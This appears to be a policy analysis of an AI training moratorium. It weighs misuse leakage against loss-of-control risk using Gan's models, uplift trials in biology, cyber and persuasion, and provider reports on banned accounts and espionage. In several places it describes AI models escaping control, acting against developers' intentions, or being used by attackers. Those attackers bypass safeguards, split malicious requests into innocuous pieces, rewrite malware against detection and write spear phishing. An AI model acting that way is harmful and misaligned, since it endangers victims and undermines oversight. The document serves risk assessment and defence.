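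The form of the equation matters more here than the number, because the follower learns from the gap between itself and the leader. A pause by the leader keeps that gap smaller than it would otherwise be, so on any date the follower is no more advanced than it would have been without the pause. The follower eventually catches up, and the freeze ends because the public can then get models above the frozen level. But without a pause, the public would have had even stronger models from both the leader and the follower. Catching up alone therefore shortens the benefit but does not make the pause harmful.

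A pause could do harm if it changed how rivals behave, which Gan's equation leaves out. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, predicts that governments outside it would invest more in AI to leap ahead, and that the researchers who care least about safety would move to their laboratories. If the resulting models had weak safeguards, or if their developers published the parameters, misuse could be higher than it would have been without a pause. That would take a strong reaction, which in the example means adding more than 9 units of harm within a year beyond what the rivals would have contributed anyway. Misusers also have less reason to move to foreign models under a training-only moratorium than under a full halt, since the best models they already use stay in service.

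Developers normally retire a model some time after releasing its successor, so a moratorium on stronger models keeps old ones in service longer. This gives attackers more time to find and share ways around the old models' safeguards, but each new bypass only gives access to abilities the model already had. Longer service would cancel the moratorium's benefit only if it raised the hazard as fast as new models would have, which in the example means doubling it every 8 months. If the hazard doubled every 24 months instead, the moratorium would still have a benefit of 6.8 units.

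The answer changes if developers cannot repair the old model. If the technical body in the MIRI draft treaty were slow to exempt refusal training from the treaty's limits, attackers could keep using bypasses that developers would otherwise have fixed or made obsolete by releasing a new model. Exempting training that only strengthens safeguards would remove most of this problem.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a frontier developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If a pause freed the capability research share and the developer gave it all to customers, they would have 95%, or 2.1 times as much as before, and the price of using its models would probably fall.

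This mechanism comes closest to cancelling the benefit in the example. If misuse rose in proportion to the computing power available to customers, the moratorium's total would be 25.3 units, compared with 21.1 without a pause. Proportional growth seems unlikely, however. Gan assumes that the value customers get rises only with the square root of the computing power they use. If misuse grew the same way, the total would be 17.4 units, leaving a benefit of 3.7.

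Misuse would grow even that much only if cost is what holds attackers back. Even models at OpenAI's Critical level were cheap by late 2026, so someone who writes fraudulent messages probably spends little on the model compared with what a single victim might pay. Cheaper tokens would matter more to a group that ran thousands of automated attacks at once. Regulators could also design the pause to prevent the problem. The AI Futures Project's options for slowing AI include a pause in which all computing power serves customers. Gan compares this with a pause in which the freed chips go to safety research and customers keep their 45%. The second kind of pause would prevent this fall in prices.

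**A moratorium denies better models to defenders as well as attackers.** Defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws, screen orders for dangerous DNA and detect fraud. This matters most if the hazard would have fallen without a pause. Suppose the ability of new models to do harm doubles every 8 months, while every 6 months better safeguards and defences halve the chance that an attempt succeeds. Without a pause, the hazard falls slowly from 1 unit a month and totals 10.1 units over a year. A moratorium that held it at 1 unit a month would bring the total to 12, so it would do harm even though the hazard never rose.

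Any fall in misuse that a pause prevents would have to come from the new models themselves, because developers can still add classifiers and account checks during a halt on training, and defenders can still use the models they have. The software industry also has a backlog of unrepaired flaws that existing models can find, so defenders could make progress for some time without stronger tools.

Delay could also do harm over a longer period. Suppose that at some level of capability defenders could repair flaws faster than attackers found them, and that misuse by hacking then largely ended. A one-year moratorium would delay that point by a year. If nobody learned anything useful during the pause, the world would go through an extra year at the frozen level, or 12 units in the example, before following the same path. Later harm would more than cancel the 9.1 units saved in the first year. Gan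 shows the same result for loss of control in the simplest case, where computing power does not grow and a pause teaches nobody anything. The pause then adds risk equal to its length multiplied by the hazard of the model in use.

Whether continued misuse cancels a pause's benefit in the long run therefore depends on whether stronger AI would eventually make society safe from misuse. This is plausible for attacks on software, where a repaired flaw stays repaired. It is much less plausible for fraud, which works on people, or for biological weapons, because defenders need time to make and distribute vaccines. If stronger AI would not make society safe from misuse within the next several years, the pause is beneficial while it lasts and does not lead to a net loss afterwards.

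### Loss of control as a separate term

A year of fraud and a small chance of permanently losing control of AI can't be measured in the same unit, so an analyst should assess them separately. A pause also affects them differently, because it immediately removes the danger from training itself, even if criminals keep misusing older models. Continued misuse reduces this part of the benefit only if it makes a loss of control more likely.

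Deployed models can themselves escape control, however, and Gan's equations show how this affects the timing of a pause. The risk that one extra month of pause removes is

m × A − w,

where A is the total hazard still to come on the way to the most capable AI, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard from the existing model during that month. At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.117 from the total.

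In Gan's scenario, developers working at full speed would take 18 months to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses top experts. The version of the pause closest to a training-only moratorium gives every chip to customers. Safety research then continues at half its usual speed, through work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying deployed models. This pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 14.8 and raises it if it starts later. If the freed chips go to safety research instead, the turning point is month 16.7. By then, the model in use is already dangerous, and little future risk remains for new safety knowledge to reduce.

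These dates depend on invented inputs, including the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. They still show that a late pause can fail to prevent even loss of control if a sufficiently dangerous model stays in use. In the scenario, the model itself could act against its developers' intentions, so blocking criminals from using it would not remove the danger.

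Competition can also reverse the result. Gan finds that if a follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on the leader's risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The cap slows the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up at high capability.

Misuse affects the loss-of-control term when it helps someone build or obtain a stronger model. A developer outside the pause could distil a deployed model or use it for AI research. An intruder could use one to steal the parameters of a stronger model that is finished but unreleased. These acts matter more as a pause goes on, because the world's stock of chips keeps growing. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it did so in month 24. Help from a deployed model would shorten both periods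 and leave the other side less time to respond.

After a misuse disaster, voters might demand that governments also withdraw the deployed models, which would reduce leakage. Or they might conclude that the pause had failed and should end, which would sacrifice its protection against loss of control because of harm it had not caused.

### How a later start raises the frozen level

A moratorium holds the hazard near the level it has reached, so each month of delay in starting it raises the misuse that continues during the pause. In the example, a moratorium that starts 8 months later freezes the hazard at 2 units a month and allows 24 units in its first year, compared with 12 for the earlier start. If open-weight models still leave 0.3 units a month, subtracting that amount gives a leakage of 8.4 units for the earlier start and 20.4 for the later one.

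The later pause also appears to achieve more. Without a pause, harm for that year totals 42.2 units, so the benefit is 18.2 units instead of 9.1. The larger number doesn't show that a government was right to wait, because a fair comparison counts both policies from the same date. Over the 20 months from the earlier start, harm without a pause totals 53.7 units. A pause throughout that period prevents 33.7 units and one that begins in month 8 prevents 18.2, so waiting results in 15.5 more units of harm.

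Some of that difference arises because the earlier pause is longer. If both pauses last exactly 12 months and development then resumes at the old speed, the total over the 20 months is 23.5 units with the early pause and 35.5 with the late one. The hazard is then 2 in both cases and follows the same path, so the total with the early pause stays 12 units lower.

A later pause could make up for this by lasting longer. In the same example, a pause that begins in month 8 must last about 22 months to match a 12-month pause that begins at once, counting all harm up to month 30. People who want to wait because they expect support for a pause to grow are in effect assuming that the added support would make the pause at least 10 months or so longer. They may be right, but misuse alone is not a reason to wait.

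The hazard may rise in jumps, such as the step from High to Critical in OpenAI's public models. If it doubled smoothly every 8 months, the frozen level would rise by 41% in four months. For hacking, the true increase between August and December 2026 could have been much larger than that, or much smaller if OpenAI's safeguards worked well.

### Positions on when to pause

The debate over timing has mostly concerned loss of control. In *Pause For Thought*, his review of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, Scott Alexander describes a "surgical pause". Its supporters would wait until just before developers create dangerous AI, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. Developers would then pause for as long as their lead over rivals allowed. If China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly less than two years. Alexander admits that nobody may know when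 AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

A surgical pause deliberately waits until models are as capable as they can be without threatening human control. The drawback is that such models could already help criminals a great deal. Alexander does not discuss what should happen to these models.

Developers could avoid much of the harm from misuse by training up to the chosen point without releasing the last models to the public, so that misusers would have only earlier models during the pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours something like this for many of the cases he considers. Under his "swift to harbor, slow to berth" policy, developers would move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so he gives great weight to the illnesses that advanced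 AI might cure, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He also considers a world that grows more dangerous during the wait. Doubling the yearly death rate before deployment, to 1 in 20, has a fairly modest effect on the best timing, though he notes that greater danger would have a larger effect.

In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued for a conditional pause. Developers would have to stop improving a model when tests showed that it had reached a set level of danger, and could continue only with sufficient evidence that it would not cause the harm. The researcher expects such a pause to attract wider support than an immediate one. It would also be easier to put in place because nobody would have to give up anything they already do, but that is true only if existing models stay in service.

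Unlike Alexander, the researcher discusses misuse, and argues that society learns to handle it by watching what people do with increasingly powerful models, and could not learn this from speculation. The argument is reasonable for small harms that show up quickly, such as fraud, but weaker for a biological attack, because the first clear sign of misuse could be the catastrophe itself.

The choice of test also affects how much misuse a conditional pause allows. The researcher's example tests whether a model can copy itself and keep running without help. A model could fail to do that and still be very useful to a fraudster, so the pause might begin long after misuse had become serious. If regulators also tested for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before release, the public would have only models that had passed those tests. This approach has limits, since under OpenAI's system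 a Critical rating leads to stronger safeguards but not necessarily to a halt.

Katja Grace, who also researches the risks of AI, argued in June 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She says that governments cannot stop development at the moment they choose, and that models will keep improving while they try. She also expects one pause to make the next easier, because people will have built the machinery for pausing and seen that it works. Her first argument applies to misuse. If a treaty took two years to come into force, the hazard in the worked example would have risen to eight times its starting level before the freeze began.

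Grace answers the claim that models are not yet dangerous by saying that some already seem dangerous to some degree and that nobody can tell how dangerous the next ones are. She does not say whether to withdraw the existing models. Her opponents worry that an early pause would look pointless if nothing bad happened, and that voters would then refuse a later one. Visible misuse of the models still in service could make that reaction less likely, or it could persuade voters that pauses don't work.

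Belrose argues that almost any realistic pause would backfire. Alexander quotes her list of likely effects, which includes illegal laboratories, loopholes in the definition of a frontier model and a race by countries outside the agreement. She also argues that safety researchers would learn less if they could study only older models, and that chips would improve during the pause, so developers would make a sudden leap when it ended.

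Belrose argues that even if developers stop improving the software, better chips make it cheaper for an existing model to produce many ideas, compare them and check its own work. She estimates that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years. It would therefore grow by about 32% during a one-year pause, much less than the 2.1-fold increase that could come from idle training chips. Over ten years it would grow 16-fold, so the argument is much stronger against a long pause. Without a pause, however, criminals would get the same chips and run stronger models on them. Her argument is therefore a reason to expect the hazard to rise during a pause, as in the second row of the table, but not by itself a reason to think the pause does harm.

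In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI accepts a similar point and, as a remedy, supports halting relevant improvements in training methods, chips and how people run models. This would keep the hazard closer to its starting level, although PauseAI concedes that software is harder to police than hardware. The group regards pausing too late as the most likely way for a pause to fail, and it wants the halt to last until developers can build AI safely. It does not call for withdrawing models already in use.

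Holden Karnofsky writes in *We're not ready* that he would have the whole world pause now if it were up to him, but he is less sure that a "partial pause" would be good. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, proposed a regulator that would quickly approve minor new uses of existing models. According to *Pause For Thought*, Manheim was surprised that a significant group wanted to return AI to its state before GPT-4 for safety reasons. Their position was the closest in the debate to a full halt.

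## Controlled experiments on how much models help attackers

The worked example had to assume a starting level for the misuse hazard because nobody has measured the real one. Researchers can measure one factor in it, uplift, by giving some people a model, leaving others with the tools they would have had anyway, and comparing how well the two groups do.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest hands-on trial of this kind in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 to use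 the internet alone.

Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together simulate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no method, and they had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The AI models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

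The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

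The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

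Other measures suggest that the models helped. People who had a model did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without one. They also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that having a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, but a threefold benefit is improbable for these people and these models.

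### Why the trial says little about a pause in late 2026

Models help novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

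One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) notes. Yet both groups in the trial named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource. If a lack of hands-on skill were the only obstacle, better models would add little, and the trial's result would still hold for the models of late 2026.

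A second look at the records makes this less likely. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main barrier.

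However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Their notebooks show that only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% from the original count. The models had often given wrong advice about what to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

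In the model group, 60 people got far enough to request materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three central tasks.

A pause that began in December 2026 would leave in use models released more than a year after most of those in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe a trial with more advanced models as future work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial) explains that rigorous long-term studies do not fit developers' release schedules, and recommends a new trial every six months. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session,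 and developers had released stronger models by then.

A training-only moratorium would ease this problem. Researchers could spend a year testing deployed models and publish results that still applied to them, apart from any gains from better scaffolding or more skilled users. Users had room to improve in 2025. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 28%, leading experts without them scored 22%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%.

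### Developers' tests with trained scientists

Developers have stronger models than outside researchers can usually test, but they have published few trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial by only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards.

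By June 2026, Anthropic was testing what scientists could do with a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, according to the model's system card. Five teams, each consisting of a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, worked on scenarios with catastrophic potential. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Outside experts graded the written results.

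Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams trying to develop a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, the level for known kinds of weapon, but not CB-2, because the model was weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from critical errors. Anthropic said the CB-2 decision was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

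These findings suggest more danger than the Active Site result, but the evidence is thinner and of a different kind. The comparison group had only three chemists, so one unusually good or bad performance would greatly shift its average. The participants also produced plans, which can earn high grades and still fail in a laboratory. In the chemistry trial, Anthropic noted physical and production obstacles that the model could not overcome. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it sells the model, although its published conclusion supported tighter restrictions on its own product.

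Anthropic's assessment of a weaker model helps estimate leakage. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June 2026, Anthropic says the model gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and that it is uncertain how much the model would speed up those with existing expertise. A full halt at that time would have withdrawn the general-access form of Mythos 5 and probably left Sonnet 5 on sale. It would therefore have prevented only the misuse that required Mythos 5's additional capability. No published trial with human participants has measured the difference between the two models.

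Evidence about novices has become scarcer as models have improved. In its review of a later version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that Anthropic already assumes several of its models can significantly help people with basic training, so its assessment concentrates on experts. The assumption is a sensible precaution, but it provides no number to replace the 1.42 from 2025.

### A simulated attack on a company network

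In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so researchers often test models without human participants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI counted the steps each model completed. It let the strongest models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but stopped some older ones at 10 million.

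AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported the first complete takeover. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier that month, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It also reported the first success on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

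| Model | AISI published | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more plausible. AISI points out that a later version of an existing model can be notably more capable. A moratorium that exempted post-training would not prevent such gains.

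AISI also measured how long a task could be before models failed more than one time in five. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two models tested that spring exceeded the trend. The worked example uses a slower doubling time, 8 months, for harm. A model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily cause twice the harm, especially if most victims were already vulnerable to shorter attacks.

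The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. The network is small, and nobody is monitoring it. The model faces no penalty for triggering an alarm, whereas a real company's staff might cut off the intruder. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

The absence of defenders could make a large difference over 32 steps. If staff had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each step, a model that always succeeded on the undefended network would complete the attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). This calculation may understate the danger, since an intruder can steal data before the last step and can try the same attack on many companies. Small organisations may also have nobody watching their networks.

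The test had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. A skilled intruder who could already take over such a network would mainly save time, up to about 20 hours per attack by AISI's estimate, while someone with no training would gain a new ability. Unlike the biology trial, the range does compare successive models on the same task. If a full halt in May 2026 had withdrawn Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 but left Opus 4.6, attackers would have been left with a model that never completed the exercise. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing AISI's hardest exercise in every run, so a pause beginning then would have left a much more capable model available.

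### Persuasion and phishing

Fraud depends on persuading people, and researchers have directly compared models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political.

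The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Even after being coached with the model that had outperformed them, the debaters were still less persuasive than the model. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed.

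The models' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This is useful to fraudsters, who can use false claims as well as true ones.

In the last experiment, participants spoke with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

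By September 2026 most of these effects had faded. Among people whom the researchers contacted again, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is much more reassuring about political influence, where a campaign needs people to hold an opinion until they vote, than about fraud, where the victim has to pay only once.

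The donation experiment still differs considerably from fraud. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they were asked to give from a small bonus they had just earned to a real, well-known charity. Fraudsters must first get a stranger to reply, then ask for a larger sum from someone who may be suspicious. Human fraudsters may also be better at fraud than canvassers are at raising money by text.

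Phishing experiments cover the first of these obstacles, getting the target to trust a message. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated 35 emails that a model had written using public social media data, and another group rated real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The first group rated the model's emails as more realistic and less suspicious than the second group rated the real ones. Suspicion was lower for emails that seemed more personal (a correlation of −0.49) and for those with a more credible sender (−0.44).

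Part of the difference may have other causes. The people who rated the real emails knew slightly more about phishing, scoring 0.58 on a test against the other group's 0.51. Criminals also send much ordinary phishing in bulk, so the comparison mixes the benefit of using a model with the benefit of tailoring each message. And the participants' ratings don't measure how many people would click on a link during a working day.

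*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an older experiment, by Heiding and colleagues from 2024, that did measure clicks. Fully automated phishing achieved a click rate of 54%, about the same as phishing by human experts, while ordinary phishing achieved 12%. The main uplift for a skilled criminal was therefore in cost, because a model can research and write to thousands of people at little expense.

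The age of these models also affects what a full halt could achieve. Tools from 2024 matched experts at getting clicks, and Opus 4.6, which raised the donations, was well behind Anthropic's best by December 2026. Withdrawing only the most capable models would still leave fraudsters with models good enough for these tasks. Leakage from this kind of fraud is therefore probably small, even if the total harm is large. Frauds that need a model to carry out many steps without help could produce more leakage.

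### From measured uplift to leakage

To use such results in the accounting, an analyst needs several other quantities. For one kind of misuse, monthly leakage is roughly

a × g × (p₁ − p₀) × h,

where a is the number of attempts, g is the share of them that get past the safeguards, and h is the harm from a success. The chance of success is p₁ with the best deployed model and p₀ with whatever would remain available under a full halt. People who don't get past the safeguards add nothing, because they end up with the same weaker tools in both cases.

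Experiments mainly measure p₁, the capability available when the freeze begins. Most compare it with the internet alone, which is too low a baseline for p₀. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says that the open-weight models her team tested were quite comparable to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of people complete a task with the internet, 8% with an open-weight model and 9% with the best deployed model. A trial against the internet alone would measure an uplift of 3 percentage points, but a full halt would prevent only 1 point of it. Adding a third group that uses open-weight models would make future trials much more useful for judging a pause.

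Even p₁ covers only part of the path to harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. RAND describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers, and says the risk is hard to test from end to end. A model that doubled success at one stage would raise the overall danger very little if most attackers failed at another.

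The experiments provide no estimate of *a*, because the participants were following a researcher's instructions. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the skill and resources for a biological attack. Better models could change *a* too, by persuading people who would have given up that they have a chance, but a trial that assigns everyone a task cannot detect that effect.

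Most of these experiments also don't test safeguards. Active Site switched off the classifiers and Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without protections, so both in effect set g to 1. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the public gets a version with safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, leakage would be a hundredth of what the same uplift would produce without them.

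## Providers' records of cyber misuse

Evidence of what people choose to attempt with AI models comes mainly from the companies that run the models, because they can see the requests. Experiments cannot provide this evidence. The companies' records include real attackers who got at least partly past the safeguards. However, a company knows only about the attackers it catches, and it usually cannot follow what they do elsewhere.

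### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts for such activity that year, but the paper includes only those with enough detail to classify.

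They summarised what each user had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a database that security teams use to describe attacks. It groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as entering a network or stealing data. The 13,873 observations from the accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median user sought Claude's help with 16 techniques.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
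|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

So most people used the model to prepare an attack, and few used it to make decisions inside a network they had entered. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any of them is missing. When they are added, someone who builds working malware still gets a substantial score even if no victim is known. The score helps investigators decide which accounts to look at first, but a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

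The average score was 46.8, and the 54 people who used Claude to move through a network averaged 56.4. Technical skill and the number of techniques were only weakly related to the rest of the score (correlations of 0.28 and 0.27). An espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out for its scaffolding, which let Claude carry out much of the attack without human help.

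In the first six months of the study, 33.5% of the accounts scored medium or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did.

### Reading the rise in risk

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this increase. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28. For detection to explain all of that rise, with no change in the mix of attackers, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to catch a higher-risk user, relative to a low-risk one, which would be a large change in half a year. A 1.5-fold improvement would have raised the share of higher-risk accounts from 33.5% to 43%, about two-fifths of the observed increase.

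Later studies of this kind will be harder to interpret. Anthropic has started tuning its detection to the techniques associated with high scores, so it will find more high-risk users even if their number stays the same.

How people used Claude changed much less than the scores did. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. Observations of account lookups on targets' systems rose by 8.9% and those of automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. These changes suggest more work inside victims' networks, but they are modest. If many accounts scored near the boundary between low and medium, a small shift in behaviour could have moved a large number across it.

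The number of risky accounts could also have fallen while their share rose. If 600 of the accounts came from the first half-year and 232 from the second, for example, the number scoring medium or higher would have fallen from 201 to 130. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the evidence they give is the change in shares.

The sample also cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse per user. That would require the number of people who misused Claude for hacking, including those Anthropic missed, and the total number of people who used Claude. The 832 accounts could be most of the company's cyber bans that year or a small fraction. Choosing accounts for their detail may also have favoured more serious cases, since someone who has a model run commands for hours probably leaves a fuller record than someone who asks it a few questions. About 80% of the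 people in the study had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs.

The half-year figures do not show why attackers' behaviour changed. Attackers may have been doing more because Anthropic had released better models, in which case a training-only moratorium would have prevented some of the increase. Or they may have learned to get more from the models they already had, and the increase would have continued during a moratorium.

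### An espionage operation and an extortion group

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. They are evidence of what some attackers achieved with deployed models, but not of how often this happens.

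One case is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic considers consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, including some they had only studied or planned to attack. Most were government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The confirmed thefts include copies of mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and mail records from at least eight organisations. They also include more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies, all taken from a government technology authority in North Africa.

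AI handled much of the routine work, including rewriting the group's malware when security products began to recognise it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who used to slow attackers down by learning to detect their tools. It adds that capable attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory".

Russian intelligence was stealing government email long before language models existed, so much of this espionage might have happened anyway. The model probably let fewer people attack more targets in less time. Withdrawing it would have removed that advantage, at least until the operators found another model that was good enough.

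The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to pressure the victim. Separately, they stole credentials for the cloud systems of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

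They also stole their victims' API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to an AI provider. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays for the attacker's use of the model, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. Three weeks is a long time, given that the group went from first access to bulk theft within hours in one of its break-ins.

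Stolen keys would also be a problem under a full halt if approved organisations kept access to the strongest models, because criminals would have a reason to steal from them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had already tried something similar, attacking about thirty AI companies in about four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The attacker obtained one AI vendor's keys to models already on sale, but every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed.

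### Familiar methods at higher speed

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) covers three groups of accounts whose users worked on malware or phishing in Russian, Korean and Chinese. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these users new offensive abilities. In the accompanying summary, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) write that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". The models refused openly malicious requests, so people mostly asked for pieces of code or text that could have had an innocent use. They then probably used the pieces elsewhere, where OpenAI could not verify what happened.

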